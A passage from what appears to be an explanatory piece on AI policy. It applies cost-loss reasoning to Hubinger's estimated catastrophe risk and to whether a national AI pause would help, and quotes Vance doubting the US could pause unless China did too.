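Governments therefore have to decide before they have conclusive evidence. Axios compares Hubinger's warning to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Passengers could refuse to fly, but a country that stops building AI may still be in danger if others continue. By the cost-loss rule, a measure that removed a 10% risk would be worth up to 10% of the loss, while one that reduced the risk to 9% would be worth up to 1%. For a loss as large as extinction, even 1% could justify great expense. But people who accept Hubinger's estimate can still disagree about whether a pause would reduce the risk at all. When an interviewer asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control,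 he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.
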